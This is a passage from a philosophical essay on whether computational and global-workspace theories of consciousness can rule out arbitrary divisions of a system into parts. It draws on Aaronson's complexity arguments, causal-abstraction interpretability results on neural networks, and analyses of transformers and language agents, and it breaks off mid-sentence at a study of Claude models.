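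These differences between brains and computers are real, but most don't make a computer's parts arbitrary. A program's running total may move around in memory and look like any other string of bits, but there is still a fact about what it is at each moment. The Number Mapper's neurons are much more arbitrary, because only the designers' list connects them with the machine. The passivity of data may matter more, though a defender of computers can answer that the processor applies the same few operations to everything it fetches. When two stored numbers have different effects, it is often because the numbers differ.

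### When the mapping does the work

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks how much work it would take to use a strange mapping. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), he considers a waterfall that can start in any of *n* states, *s*₁ to *sₙ*, and ends in a different final state for each, *t*₁ to *tₙ*. Let *σ* be any rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to *n*, which we can take to encode a chess program. If we label each initial state *sᵢ* with *i* and each final state *tᵢ* with *σ*(*i*), the waterfall turns each *i* into *σ*(*i*), so it seems to play chess.

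Suppose someone wants to use the waterfall in an actual game. They have to convert the position on the board into an initial state, let the water fall, and convert the final state into a move. But to label the final states correctly, they need to know *σ* already, so the conversion itself has to find the good moves. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is another that plays equally well without it and needs about as much time and memory. He has no proof, but it is very plausible for natural waterfalls.

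Computer scientists had a similar difficulty defining the hardest problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, which means roughly that the time doesn't grow too quickly as the problem gets bigger. They wanted to count a problem as one of the hardest if a device that solved it would let us solve all the others in polynomial time. But every problem in the class meets this condition, because we can ignore the device and solve the others directly. One common remedy is to allow the translation between problems so little memory that it probably couldn't solve them alone. Similarly, Aaronson argues that calling a waterfall's computation equivalent to a chess program's has content only if the translation between them is too weak to play chess.

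The corresponding test for a division into parts is how hard it is to work out a part's value from the total state. In the vending machine with two registers, we just read one register. In the box that keeps a list of coins, we have to go through the whole list, using the vending machine's own table to keep track of the credit. The sorting rule therefore contains a complete vending machine, which is why we find one when we apply it.

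The length of a sorting rule and its running time expose different tricks. The rule for the list of coins is short, but it takes longer with every coin. The catalog for the bucket is quick to use because each ripple has its own entry, but it roughly doubles in length with every further coin. A good measure has to charge for both. (One that Leonid Levin devised adds a program's length in bits to the logarithm of its running time.)

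The test also handles encrypted memory, which was a problem for the region rule. Anyone with the key can decrypt the running total with the same modest effort, whatever the program is calculating. The rule for finding the running total involves decryption but doesn't do the program's calculation, so the running total passes the test.

We can't just adopt the limit on memory that computer scientists use, however. Tracking the credit through a list of coins requires remembering only one of three amounts at a time, no matter how long the list is, so a translation with very little memory could still do the tracking itself. For an automaton this simple, we have to require that the sorting rule use far fewer resources than the automaton does. Whatever the exact limit, both labellings of the wheel are well within it, since each needs only a table of four entries. So are both voltage thresholds for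 Shagrir's gates and both pairs of variables for the pendulums.

### Choosing a language and a cut-off

How simple a rule is may depend on the language we write it in. In the standard example, from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date, say January 1, 2030, and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue before that date and green afterwards. To us, "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue". But to express what we mean by "green", people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to say that emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards.

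Aaronson answers that the choice of vocabulary usually makes only a limited difference. Speakers of the other language can define "green" once and then use it as often as they like. More exactly, let *K_P*(*x*) be the length of the shortest program in language *P* that produces a string *x*, and let *K_Q*(*x*) be the same for language *Q*. If both are general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant *c* such that for every *x*

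> |*K_P*(*x*) − *K_Q*(*x*)| ≤ *c*

The constant is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. It matters less as the strings get longer, so Aaronson thinks the grue problem fades as the things we want to learn become more complicated.

But the constant may be very large compared with the description of a single system. Someone could invent a language with one short word for the bucket's whole 20-coin catalog. That word would help little once a 21st coin was added, so the advantage disappears over longer and longer runs. A brain, however, is one finite system, and we want to know about that brain, not a series of ever larger ones.

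A single case can also belong to several series. Aaronson's example is the question of whether 432,150 is composite, meaning a product of smaller whole numbers. This is hard for a person to answer when treated as a question about large numbers in general, but trivial when treated as one about numbers that end in 0. Similarly, we could extend the bucket to more coins, more kinds of coins or more water, and the catalog might grow differently in each series.

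Comparing the lengths of rules and programs within one language is more reliable. Suppose a language has a single word for "the credit that results from this list of coins". The sorting rule for the list-keeping box is then very short, but so is a program for a vending machine, because it can use the same word. The rule is still about as long as a program for the machine it is supposed to reveal, so the box still fails the test. This comparison doesn't help with every invented language, because the bucket's catalog also depends on the physics of ripples. Aaronson acknowledges that language can't be the whole answer. He thinks the question of why "green" fits the world better than "grue" is mainly about the world, so the simplicity test still needs something like Lewis's natural properties for its basic vocabulary.

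Then there is the cut-off. A sorting rule can be a little too complicated or far too complicated, while many people believe that a system is either conscious or not. Shiller notes that naturalness has the same problem, and he suggests that physicalist functionalists may have to accept that consciousness is vague. Someone could answer that the exact limit rarely matters, because the gap between looking at one register and consulting the bucket's catalog is so wide. That is a good answer for rocks and buckets. But Shiller thinks that real digital computers lie somewhere between a brain and the Number Mapper, and there the choice of a limit could decide the case. (Researchers who match algorithms to neural networks also have to decide how complex a matching rule may be.)

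### What a part is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its purpose is only to pump. If functional parts must have purposes in this sense, that requirement seems to rule out most gerrymandered variables, since nothing in a rock has a purpose.

Robert Cummins proposed a less strict account in 1975, on which a part's function is the capacity we cite when we explain what the whole system can do. The heart's function is to pump blood if we are explaining circulation, and to make sounds if we are explaining what a doctor hears in the chest. Ruth Millikan objected that clouds would then have the function of making rain, since this is what they contribute to the water cycle. Cummins did say that such an explanation is worth giving only if it explains a sophisticated capacity through simpler ones in a complex arrangement. But how well an explanation meets this condition is again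 a matter of degree. If we can explain the pendulums' motion with either *x* and *y* or *s* and *d*, all four variables have functions on this account.

Millikan's *proper functions* depend on history instead. Roughly, a heart's proper function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and that explains why there are still hearts. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but that isn't their proper function because it didn't help our ancestors survive. For artifacts, a designer's intentions can play a similar role, as when we say that a hammer is for driving nails.

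Gualtiero Piccinini's *mechanistic account* of computation relies on purposes. On this account, a physical system computes only if it is a mechanism with the function of manipulating states according to a rule that doesn't depend on what the states are made of. He and Corey Maley explain functions without appealing to history. On their view, a trait or an artifact has a function if it makes a stable contribution to the goals of organisms, which include survival and whatever the organisms want.

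Both accounts exclude the rock but not the bucket. Its designer built the output device so that the water would keep a record of the coins, and the customers get their drinks from it. If a designer's intentions or a user's goals can give something a purpose, the water has one. A designer could even divide the water in two and intend each half to hold the value of one register.

Purposes also depend on more than the system itself. Suppose two engineers build identical wheels, one meant as a binary counter and the other as two bits that affect each other in a loop. If the designer's purpose determines which parts a wheel has, only the second wheel contains a loop. This may be acceptable for wheels, but it would be strange if two identical brains differed in consciousness for a similar reason.

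Natural selection acts on what the whole animal does, and evolution has no intentions that could settle which division of a brain into parts is the real one. If two divisions describe the same processes equally well, both describe the processes that helped the animal's ancestors survive. Selection could favor one division only if past mutations had changed its parts separately, for instance by altering memory without affecting attention. A biologist might find evidence of such mutations, but looking for them would be a historical version of the test for separate handles, and mutations might well have changed the parts of both divisions separately.

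### A brain assembled by chance

Suppose particles in empty space happen to form an atom-for-atom duplicate of your brain as it is while you are eating apple pie. Physicists and philosophers call this a Boltzmann brain. It has no ancestors and no designer, so on Millikan's account none of its parts has a proper function. If consciousness required parts with proper functions, the duplicate would not experience any taste.

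Millikan accepts that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs. Shiller thinks a similar verdict is reasonable for computation but not for consciousness. A chance copy of a laptop running Windows might not really be a computer running Windows, just as ink that happened to form the same shapes as Shakespeare's complete works might not really be his works. It makes less sense to say that an exact copy of your brain has no experiences because of where it came from. Shiller infers that if computation depends on purpose or meaning, consciousness must depend on something less tied to context.

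Piccinini and Maley's account gives a better result in a less extreme version of the story. Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a living copy of a man. The copy's organs, such as his heart and eyes, contribute to his survival even though they have no history. But a Boltzmann brain would last only a moment in empty space, so nothing in it could make a *stable* contribution to survival. Most people who think the swamp copy is conscious would probably say the same of the Boltzmann brain during that moment.

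A functionalist could insist that both copies lack experience. But a functionalist who answered Maudlin and Bishop by appealing to a system's *present* structure would then be giving up the principle behind that answer, because evolutionary history would now decide which parts a brain has.

### Equal information

In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Neal Anderson and Piccinini set a condition on mappings that they call *physical-computational equivalence*. The physical states of a computing system must carry neither more nor less information about the computation than the formal states they map to.

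This condition explains what is wrong with many of the earlier constructions. When Putnam's rock is in *s*₃, its total state reveals that the automaton is at its third step, whereas the formal state *A* reveals only that the step is odd. The box's list of coins contains every coin that went in, whereas "10 cents" leaves open whether the customer inserted one coin or two. The clock, the input memory and the exploding machine also fail because they rely on records that the automaton doesn't keep. So the condition excludes exactly the states that supported the strong triviality thesis, without a scale of naturalness or an appeal to purpose.

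But an ordinary vending machine also keeps records, because the coins in its till show how the last customer paid. The machine passes only if we apply the condition to its registers and leave out the till. There are good reasons to do this, but it means we have already picked out the parts that do the computing.

The condition is also very strict when applied to Shagrir's gate. The gate's output has three voltage levels, and the AND and OR readings each treat two of them as the same. On both readings, the exact voltage therefore gives more information about the inputs than the formal output does. If it is followed exactly, the condition rejects both readings and leaves only the three-level description, which Shagrir considered ad hoc for minds.

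The condition changes nothing for the wheel. Under both the binary and the loop labelling, each position of the pointer corresponds to exactly one pair of bits, so the physical states carry exactly as much information as the formal states. The same is true of the pendulums, because anyone who knows *s* and *d* can work out *x* and *y*, and vice versa.

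## Matching neural networks to arbitrary algorithms

Nobody can measure a brain well enough to try out different ways of dividing it into parts, but a researcher can read every number inside an artificial neural network, change any of them and run the network again. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find out which algorithms networks carry out, so they need a working test for whether a network contains an algorithm's parts. Arbitrary groupings have turned out to be a problem for these tests too.

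A typical neural network is made up of layers. Each layer contains a list of numbers, called its *activations*, which the network calculates from the previous layer's list. Each position in a list is a neuron.

### Swapping values between inputs

The test is part of a framework called causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses an example from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. *L* records whether the left pair matches, *R* records whether the right pair does, and the answer is "yes" if *L* and *R* agree.

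To test whether a network uses this algorithm, we proceed as follows.

1. Choose a layer and rewrite its activations as an equally long list of new variables. The rule for doing so is the *alignment map*. It must be invertible, so that we can turn the new variables back into activations.
2. Assign one group of new variables to *L* and another to *R*. Some can be left over.
3. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. In the base run, replace the values of the *L* group with those from the source run, translate everything back into activations, and let the network finish.
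4. Check whether the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give if we swapped its *L* in the same way.

Suppose the base shows two circles and two stars, and the left pair in the source is a circle and a square. The correct answer for the base is "yes", but after the swap it should be "no", because *L* now records a mismatch. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's. Instead of designing the map by hand, researchers usually use a method called distributed alignment search, which adjusts the map step by step to increase the agreement.

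Every choice of a map and groups divides the layer into parts. The parts can even be changed separately, since each swap changes only one group.

The simplest map leaves the activations as they are, so each part is a set of neurons. A linear map combines activations in fixed proportions, as when we replaced the pendulums' angles *x* and *y* with their sum and difference. A nonlinear map can rearrange the possible activations in any way that keeps different activations distinct.

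### Why a match always exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test excludes almost nothing if we allow every invertible map. Their theorem says that a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
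- Every layer keeps all inputs distinct, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task that the algorithm solves.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, meets the second condition with probability 1 when its weights are random, provided it calculates with exact real numbers.

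A small example with four inputs shows how the proof works. The algorithm in this example solves the pairs task with *L* as its only intermediate variable and gets everything else from the input.

| Input | Left pair | Right pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | match | match | yes |
| 2 | match | no match | no |
| 3 | no match | match | no |
| 4 | no match | no match | yes |

We describe the layer with two new variables, *u* and *v*, assigning *u* to *L* and leaving *v* unassigned. The map sends the activations for input 1 to (*u*, *v*) = (1, 1), those for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Since *u* alone identifies the input, it also determines the value of *L*.

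Now let input 1 be the base and input 3 the source. Swapping *u* produces (3, 1), a combination that never occurs when the network runs normally. The left pair doesn't match in input 3 and the right pair matches in input 1, so the algorithm outputs "no". We are free to choose which activations (3, 1) stands for, so we choose unused ones that lead the network to output "no".

The third condition guarantees that such activations exist, and there are infinitely many because a tiny change in them doesn't alter a clear answer. So each of the twelve mixed combinations can have its own activations. The four unmixed ones don't need special activations, since the network already answers them correctly. The construction also works for an infinite list of inputs, because there are always more possible activations than combinations.

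A network that keeps every input distinct plays the role of Chalmers's input memory. The construction also resembles his exploding machine, except that the network doesn't need to grow, because a single real number can hold infinitely many digits. More importantly, the exploding machine had to respond correctly to unusual mixtures through its own causal workings. In the network, we translate each mixture into activations that already lead to the right answer, so the step that combines input 3 with input 1 happens in the map.

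The theorem doesn't conflict with the limits on relabelling a finite system such as the wheel, because a layer has infinitely many activations that no input produces, and the map can use them in whatever way the match requires.

"Any algorithm" means any algorithm for the task that the network already performs, so the theorem doesn't imply that a network for recognizing cats also plays chess. The swaps can only insert values that some input produces, possibly after earlier swaps, so the theorem doesn't cover setting a variable to an arbitrary value. Sutter and colleagues also consider only algorithms and networks without loops, although a loop can often be unrolled into a series of steps.

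The proof as it stands also needs infinite precision, which real computers don't have. A number stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 possible values, too few to give every English sentence its own. A large group of such numbers could distinguish many more sentences, but the proof doesn't cover that case. The proof also assumes complete knowledge of the network, and it doesn't establish whether anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples.

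### Near-perfect matches before training

Sutter and colleagues investigated this last question experimentally. They first trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the pairs task, until it was right more than 99% of the time. With nonlinear maps, the network's match with the *L* and *R* algorithm was nearly perfect in all three layers. With linear maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, so a researcher using only those maps might conclude that the network had stopped using these variables by then. For an untrained network, whose weights were still random, the most complex maps reached an accuracy of over 80%.

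Sutter and colleagues had less success with an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and then calculates the answer in one step. All the maps scored about 50% on it, which is chance. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of the nonlinear map they used, since further experiments suggested that the first object could still be identified from the activations.

Their second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the first or the second person named is the giver, and the algorithm outputs the other person's name. After a swap from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the model should answer "Kristi" instead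 of "Juana".

Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Nonlinear maps nevertheless matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect before any training. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because an untrained model fails the theorem's fifth condition. The smaller models matched less well after training, possibly because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which made the inputs harder for the map to separate.

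Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the largest model at different stages of training. The model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A nonlinear map with eight layers was close to perfect from the start, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps were close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

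An untrained language model has no method for working out who received the mango, so the map must have supplied one. The map also worked on sentences that weren't used to train it, so it hadn't just memorized individual sentences. But its accuracy was low when the test sentences contained entirely new names. It seems to have learned something tied to particular names rather than a general variable for who the giver is.

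### Restricting the map to linear functions

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. A linear map has to treat all activations by the same fixed rule, so it can't pick a convenient destination for each mixture. Geiger and colleagues note that there is also some independent reason to look for linear encodings, since later stages of a system can read them easily. In a network trained on the pairs task, earlier researchers found no set of neurons that corresponded to *L* or *R*, but a rotation of the activations was enough to reveal both. (A rotation is a linear map that preserves all distances.)

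A related remedy is to use untrained networks as controls and count a match as evidence only if the same kind of map does much worse on the network before training. In the experiment with names, the eight-layer map fails this test and the linear map passes.

Both remedies may also reject real variables. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained by Róbert Csordás and others to repeat sequences of symbols, that use the direction of a list of numbers to store a symbol's identity and the list's magnitude to store the symbol's position in the sequence. No linear map can separate the two. A nonlinear map powerful enough to find such variables may also find variables in a random network, and then the control can't show whether the variables in the trained network are real. Sutter and colleagues lean toward linear maps in the case of the names, but admit they can't formally justify this.

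In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out a more serious problem: linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. They imagine adding one neuron to a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". The neuron's value, *a*, is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect what the model writes.

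A little arithmetic can make it look influential. Suppose another quantity, *b*, determines the verb, which is plural if *b* is above zero and singular if *b* is below zero. "The man" gives *a* = −1 and *b* = −1, while "the woman" gives *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. Now describe the layer by *a* and *c*, where

> *c* = *b* − *a*

For "the man", *c* is 0. If we insert the value of *a* from "the woman" and keep *c* at 0, *b* becomes 1, and the model outputs "the man are". The subject's gender now seems to control whether the verb is plural.

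The neuron *a* is the same in both descriptions and has no effect in either sense relevant to the model. Changing it makes a difference only because holding *c* fixed requires changing *b* too. Similarly, the role of the wheel's first bit depended on which variable we paired it with.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a *parasite feature*. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever one direction in a layer separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A rotation can do the same under stricter conditions. They then found a map that links gender to verb number in a Pythia model with a billion parameters.

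Their other example is more worrying because it looks like a real discovery. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, solves over 99% of two-digit additions. It might use the method children learn at school, with a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations didn't reveal such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map apparently did.

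However, when the researchers removed the two dimensions where they had found the variable using the map, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%. The model therefore seems to add without relying on this variable, though other parts of the network may have compensated for the loss.

So we also need evidence that a variable does something when the network runs normally. This is close to Chalmers's suggested requirement of causal relevance. Comparison with an untrained network probably wouldn't reveal the problem in the gender example, because a network has to be trained before anything in it reliably controls whether a verb is plural.

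### Several algorithms in one network

Even if we could exclude every parasite, a network might match more than one algorithm. Sutter and colleagues report that Maxime Méloux and others demonstrated this in 2025 and also found that one algorithm can match different sets of variables in the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment map between a network and an algorithm isn't unique. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even perfect agreement under interventions isn't enough to locate each of the algorithm's variables in the network.

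Geiger and colleagues construct a circuit that makes the ambiguity easy to see. Like the original algorithm for the pairs task, it calculates *L*. But instead of calculating *R*, it calculates the final answer, *W*, directly from all four objects, and then copies *W* to the output. No component records whether the right pair matches. Yet we can work this out from *L* and *W*:

| *L* | *W* | *R* |
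|---|---|---|
| match | yes | match |
| match | no | no match |
| no match | yes | no match |
| no match | no | match |

This translation is invertible and works for every input. It is also far simpler than the maps in the proof, which need a separate entry for every combination of inputs. Under it, the circuit implements the original algorithm, but that leaves the question of whether the circuit really contains *R*.

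One reason to doubt it is that interventions on the circuit are awkward. To set *L* to "match" without affecting *R*, we have to fix *L* and also rewire *W* so that it depends only on the right pair. But Geiger and colleagues point out that ordinary trained networks often need similar changes. After a rotation, a single variable of the algorithm may be spread over many neurons, and intervening on it means replacing the rules that several of those neurons follow. If we didn't count such interventions, we would have to exclude the standard cases in which researchers think they have found an algorithm.

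Allowing only linear maps would exclude this translation. If we write "match" and "yes" as 1 and their opposites as −1, *R* is the product of *L* and *W*, which no linear map can calculate. But the restriction would still allow both divisions of the pendulums.

### Implementing without explaining

Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's, but they are willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm the theorem matches to it. They see little to object to on an interventionist account of causation like Woodward's, because we can use the match to control the network in all the ways the algorithm describes, and we can change one variable while leaving the others alone.

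They add that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to learn the required maps. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the other experiments produced near-perfect matches. So the difficulty of finding the maps is a weak reason to dismiss the theorem.

Their main reply is that an algorithm can be implemented in this minimal sense without explaining much. A good explanation should help us predict what a system will do with new inputs. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces because she uses *L* and *R*, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows once she can tell up from down. A map we constructed one combination at a time gives us no reason to expect this.

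The low accuracy for new names is the kind of failure Geiger and colleagues have in mind. They also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle changed versions of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers should be able to do so whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

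This seems a sensible standard for research on neural networks, but a theory of consciousness needs something else. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the kind of system and with what we want to explain, but whether a system feels pain shouldn't depend on what we want to explain. One could answer that whether a map keeps working for new inputs is an objective fact, even if only some people care about it. But several maps may keep working equally well, as the translation between *W* and *R* does for every possible input.

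Geiger and colleagues also say that if we wanted to explain only one precisely specified set of responses, by one system at one time, it is hard to see what more we could demand than the minimal kind of match. They think researchers are almost never in this position. But someone who asks whether a system is in pain right now is in nearly that position, because it is unclear why the answer should depend on how well the system would later learn to compare arrows.

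## Whether global workspace theory can say what its modules are

A theory of consciousness could avoid these difficulties by describing its parts so precisely that only one way of dividing up a system would fit. Global workspace theory is a good test of whether this can be done, because several groups of researchers have turned it into lists of conditions for machines to meet. The lists describe in some detail how the modules and the workspace exchange information, but they are much vaguer about what makes something a module.

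### What the conditions require

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that if the theory is correct, a system is conscious if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. It contains a set of modules that process information in parallel.
2. The modules produce representations that compete to enter a workspace through a bottleneck. Both the activity of the modules (bottom-up attention) and the present state of the workspace (top-down attention) influence which ones win.
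3. The workspace maintains these representations and works on them, partly to make them more coherent with one another and over time.
4. The workspace broadcasts the results back to sufficiently many of the modules.

A 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues contains a similar but stricter list. The workspace must have a smaller capacity than the modules combined, its contents must be available to *all* modules, and it must be able to query the modules one after another to carry out complex tasks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini relaxed the first two requirements because of thought experiments. You wouldn't become unconscious if your working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand, or if someone gave you an extra module that sent information to the workspace but received none.

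Neither list explains how to tell one module from another. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say only that modules are relatively autonomous and specific to particular tasks. The 2023 report requires specialized systems that can operate in parallel. In 2026, Butlin, Long and two colleagues gave a slightly fuller description, asking for subsystems "capable of sophisticated internal computational work". It appears in their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues 2026), a collection of invited responses to a study of language models.

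Other researchers have described modules differently. Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai proposed in 2021 giving each module its own layer of representations, trained to encode the important features of one kind of input. Arthur Juliani and colleagues wrote in 2022 that what counts as a module in the brain changes from moment to moment, depending on activity across several regions.

These descriptions all apply to modules we have already picked out. We have to decide that there are two processes before we can ask whether they run in parallel, or whether a layer of representations belongs to one of them. Specialization doesn't settle how many modules there are either, because the visual system is one module if the task is seeing, and several if the tasks are recognizing colors, movements and faces.

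The number of modules matters. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's software character has one module for perception, one for belief, and one for desires and plans. Its workspace sends information back to the last two but not to perception. That is enough for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, but the character fails the stricter requirement of a broadcast to all modules. If we count perception and belief as a single module for information about the world, the workspace reaches every module and the same program passes. If the character had five senses and we counted each as a module, the workspace would reach only two modules out of seven.

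One could answer that the programmer wrote separate code for perception and belief, and that the two do different things. Perception rates new observations by their likely relevance, while belief rates stored items and draws conclusions from them. This is a good reason to count them as separate modules, but it depends on a designer's plan, which we don't have for brains or for the inside of a trained network.

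### A labelled alarm panel

We can also meet the conditions by labelling, as we did with the vending machine's registers. Suppose an alarm panel has a smoke module, a burglar module and a workspace with room for one word. At every tick of a clock, two sensors each send a reading of 0, 1 or 2, and the panel follows three rules:

- The smoke module's next level is the smoke reading, plus 1 if the workspace holds "smoke".
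- The burglar module's next level is the burglar reading, plus 1 if the workspace holds "burglar".
- The workspace's next word is the one whose module has the higher level at present. If the levels are equal, the old word stays.

A screen shows the word in the workspace. This is a crude version of what the theory describes. The modules work in parallel and compete for a single place, the winning word goes back to both of them, and it affects the next round of the competition. (The panel does very little with the word once it is in the workspace, so it is weakest on the third condition.)

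A second device stores only a list of all the readings it has received. It looks up that list in a gigantic catalog, which pairs each possible list with a word to show on the screen. We label each list with the values that the panel's three parts would have had after those readings.

| Latest readings (smoke, burglar) | Smoke module | Burglar module | Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | 0 | smoke |
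| 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | smoke |
| 0, 2 | 1 | 2 | smoke |
| 0, 2 | 1 | 2 | burglar |

As with the list of coins, every transition is correct because we used the rules to work out the labels. A dial can also supply combinations that no list produces, such as both modules at level 3. So if correct transitions were enough, the list-keeper would have two modules competing for a workspace.

But it fails the tests from the earlier sections. The same list determines all three values, so none of them has a location of its own. Also, no operation changes only the workspace in every case. Adding the readings "0, 2" to the list in the third row of the table changes only the workspace, but adding them to the empty list changes both modules and leaves the workspace at "smoke". We would have to calculate the labels each time to find out which edit had the effect we wanted. In the real panel, a technician could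 just overwrite the word. Someone could also put a different word on the list-keeper's screen, but at the next tick the catalog would supply the next word regardless of the change.

Finally, the labelling rule does the computation, as it did for the list of coins, because finding the word in the "workspace" requires applying the panel's three rules to the whole list. These are good reasons to say that the list-keeper has no workspace, but none of them appears among the four conditions, so supporters of the theory have to add them.

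### Workspaces made of a few neurons

The original panel passes these additional tests, but hardly anyone would call it conscious. Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner raised this kind of problem in 2007 with their small network argument. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini present it, networks of around ten neurons can have the difference between local and global processing that the theory relies on, which suggests that this difference isn't sufficient for consciousness.

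Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini sketch an even smaller example, with five neurons. Two sensory neurons respond to different inputs and count as perceptual modules. They send signals to a neuron that controls entry to the workspace, and a second workspace neuron does the processing. It sends its result to a neuron that moves a robotic limb and back to the two sensory neurons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that this system comes close to meeting their conditions, and that one with a few more neurons might meet them completely.

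They answer that most functional theories have the same problem, because a good theory should be simple, and small systems can usually satisfy simple theories. They are open to adding another condition, such as the ability to think or act as an agent, or a point of view in Peter Godfrey-Smith's sense, which involves telling the effects of one's own actions apart from other changes. A five-neuron network plausibly has none of these, but they believe that a language agent (a program that uses a language model to pursue goals) has them or could easily acquire them.

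Butlin and Long's phrase about sophisticated internal work would also exclude modules made of one neuron, although they don't say how sophisticated the work must be. Without some limit like this, the theory implies too many workspaces even inside a brain. A brain contains so many small groups of neurons that it would be surprising if none had roughly this wiring. Unlike the labelled lists, these groups are compact and have separate parts, so nobody could dismiss them as artificial.

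A defender could point out that a workspace has to reach enough of the system's modules, and that five neurons reach only a tiny share of a brain's modules. But if we treat those five neurons as a system by themselves, they reach all of its modules. So the theory needs a rule for which collections of parts count as systems, as well as one for which parts count as modules.

### Dividing a transformer

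Several parts of a transformer could reasonably count as its modules or its workspace, and it isn't obvious which do. For each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to, so it is a natural choice for the workspace.

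The modules could be the *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, or they could be whole layers. In many recent models, each layer also contains small networks called *experts*, and a router selects a few of them for each position. These experts could also be the modules. At a coarser scale, we could count a language agent's entire language model as one module, alongside a memory store and tools such as a search engine, with a shared text as the workspace.

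| Modules | Specialized and parallel? | Competition for entry? | Does the workspace maintain and process? | Broadcast back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | In parallel within a layer, and some specialize | No, every head adds its output | It maintains, but the layers process | Only to later layers |
| Layers | No, they run one after another | No | It maintains, but the layers process | Only to later layers |
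| Experts | In parallel within a layer, and specialized to some degree | Experts compete, but before they have produced anything | It maintains, but the layers process | Only to selected experts in later layers |
| Language model, memory and tools | If the program runs them at the same time | If the program selects what enters the text | The text maintains, but the language model processes | Mainly to the language model |

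None of these divisions meets all four conditions on a strict reading, though there is plenty to support a generous one. Experts come closest to the competition the theory describes, because the router selects them based on the residual stream, which resembles top-down attention. But the bottom-up part is missing, since an expert that isn't selected never produces a representation that could compete.

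Whether the workspace has limited capacity also depends on how we count. Take a transformer with 32 layers, whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position. Each layer has 32 heads that produce 128 numbers each. The heads of one layer therefore produce 4,096 numbers, as many as the stream holds, so there is no bottleneck, but if we count the heads of all layers, they produce 131,072 numbers, and the stream is much smaller than their combined output. The 2023 report used transformers as a contrast to workspaces because it classified transformers with designs in which parts interact in pairs.

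The broadcast condition leads to a similar choice. While a transformer computes its next word, information moves only to later layers, so none returns to the components that produced it. But once the model has written the word, it processes that word from the first layer on. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that we could regard this loop as one way the model uses its workspace, although very little information gets through at each step. If we include the loop, every head and every layer receives the broadcast.

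Language agents raise a further problem about what makes modules distinct. In Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's design, a single language model can do the processing for perception, belief and planning. If a module is whatever does the processing, there is only one. But they say it makes no difference whether an agent uses one language model, several, or partly hand-written code. Block's refrigerator factory, in which one assembly line can do two jobs, supports their view. But if one model can count as several modules, then a program that sends the same language model a text to translate and a sum to calculate at the same time also has two specialized modules working in parallel.

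The tests that excluded the list-keeping device don't help us choose here, because all the candidates pass them. We can find each head and each expert in the hardware description, switch it off while the others keep working, and read its output directly. We can do the same with an agent's memory and tools.

### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a workspace in several Claude models without looking for modules first. Anthropic, which makes the models, published the study in July 2026. The researchers started from verbal report, because scientists commonly take people's ability to report something as a sign that they are conscious of it.

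For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer, at the same position and at all later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

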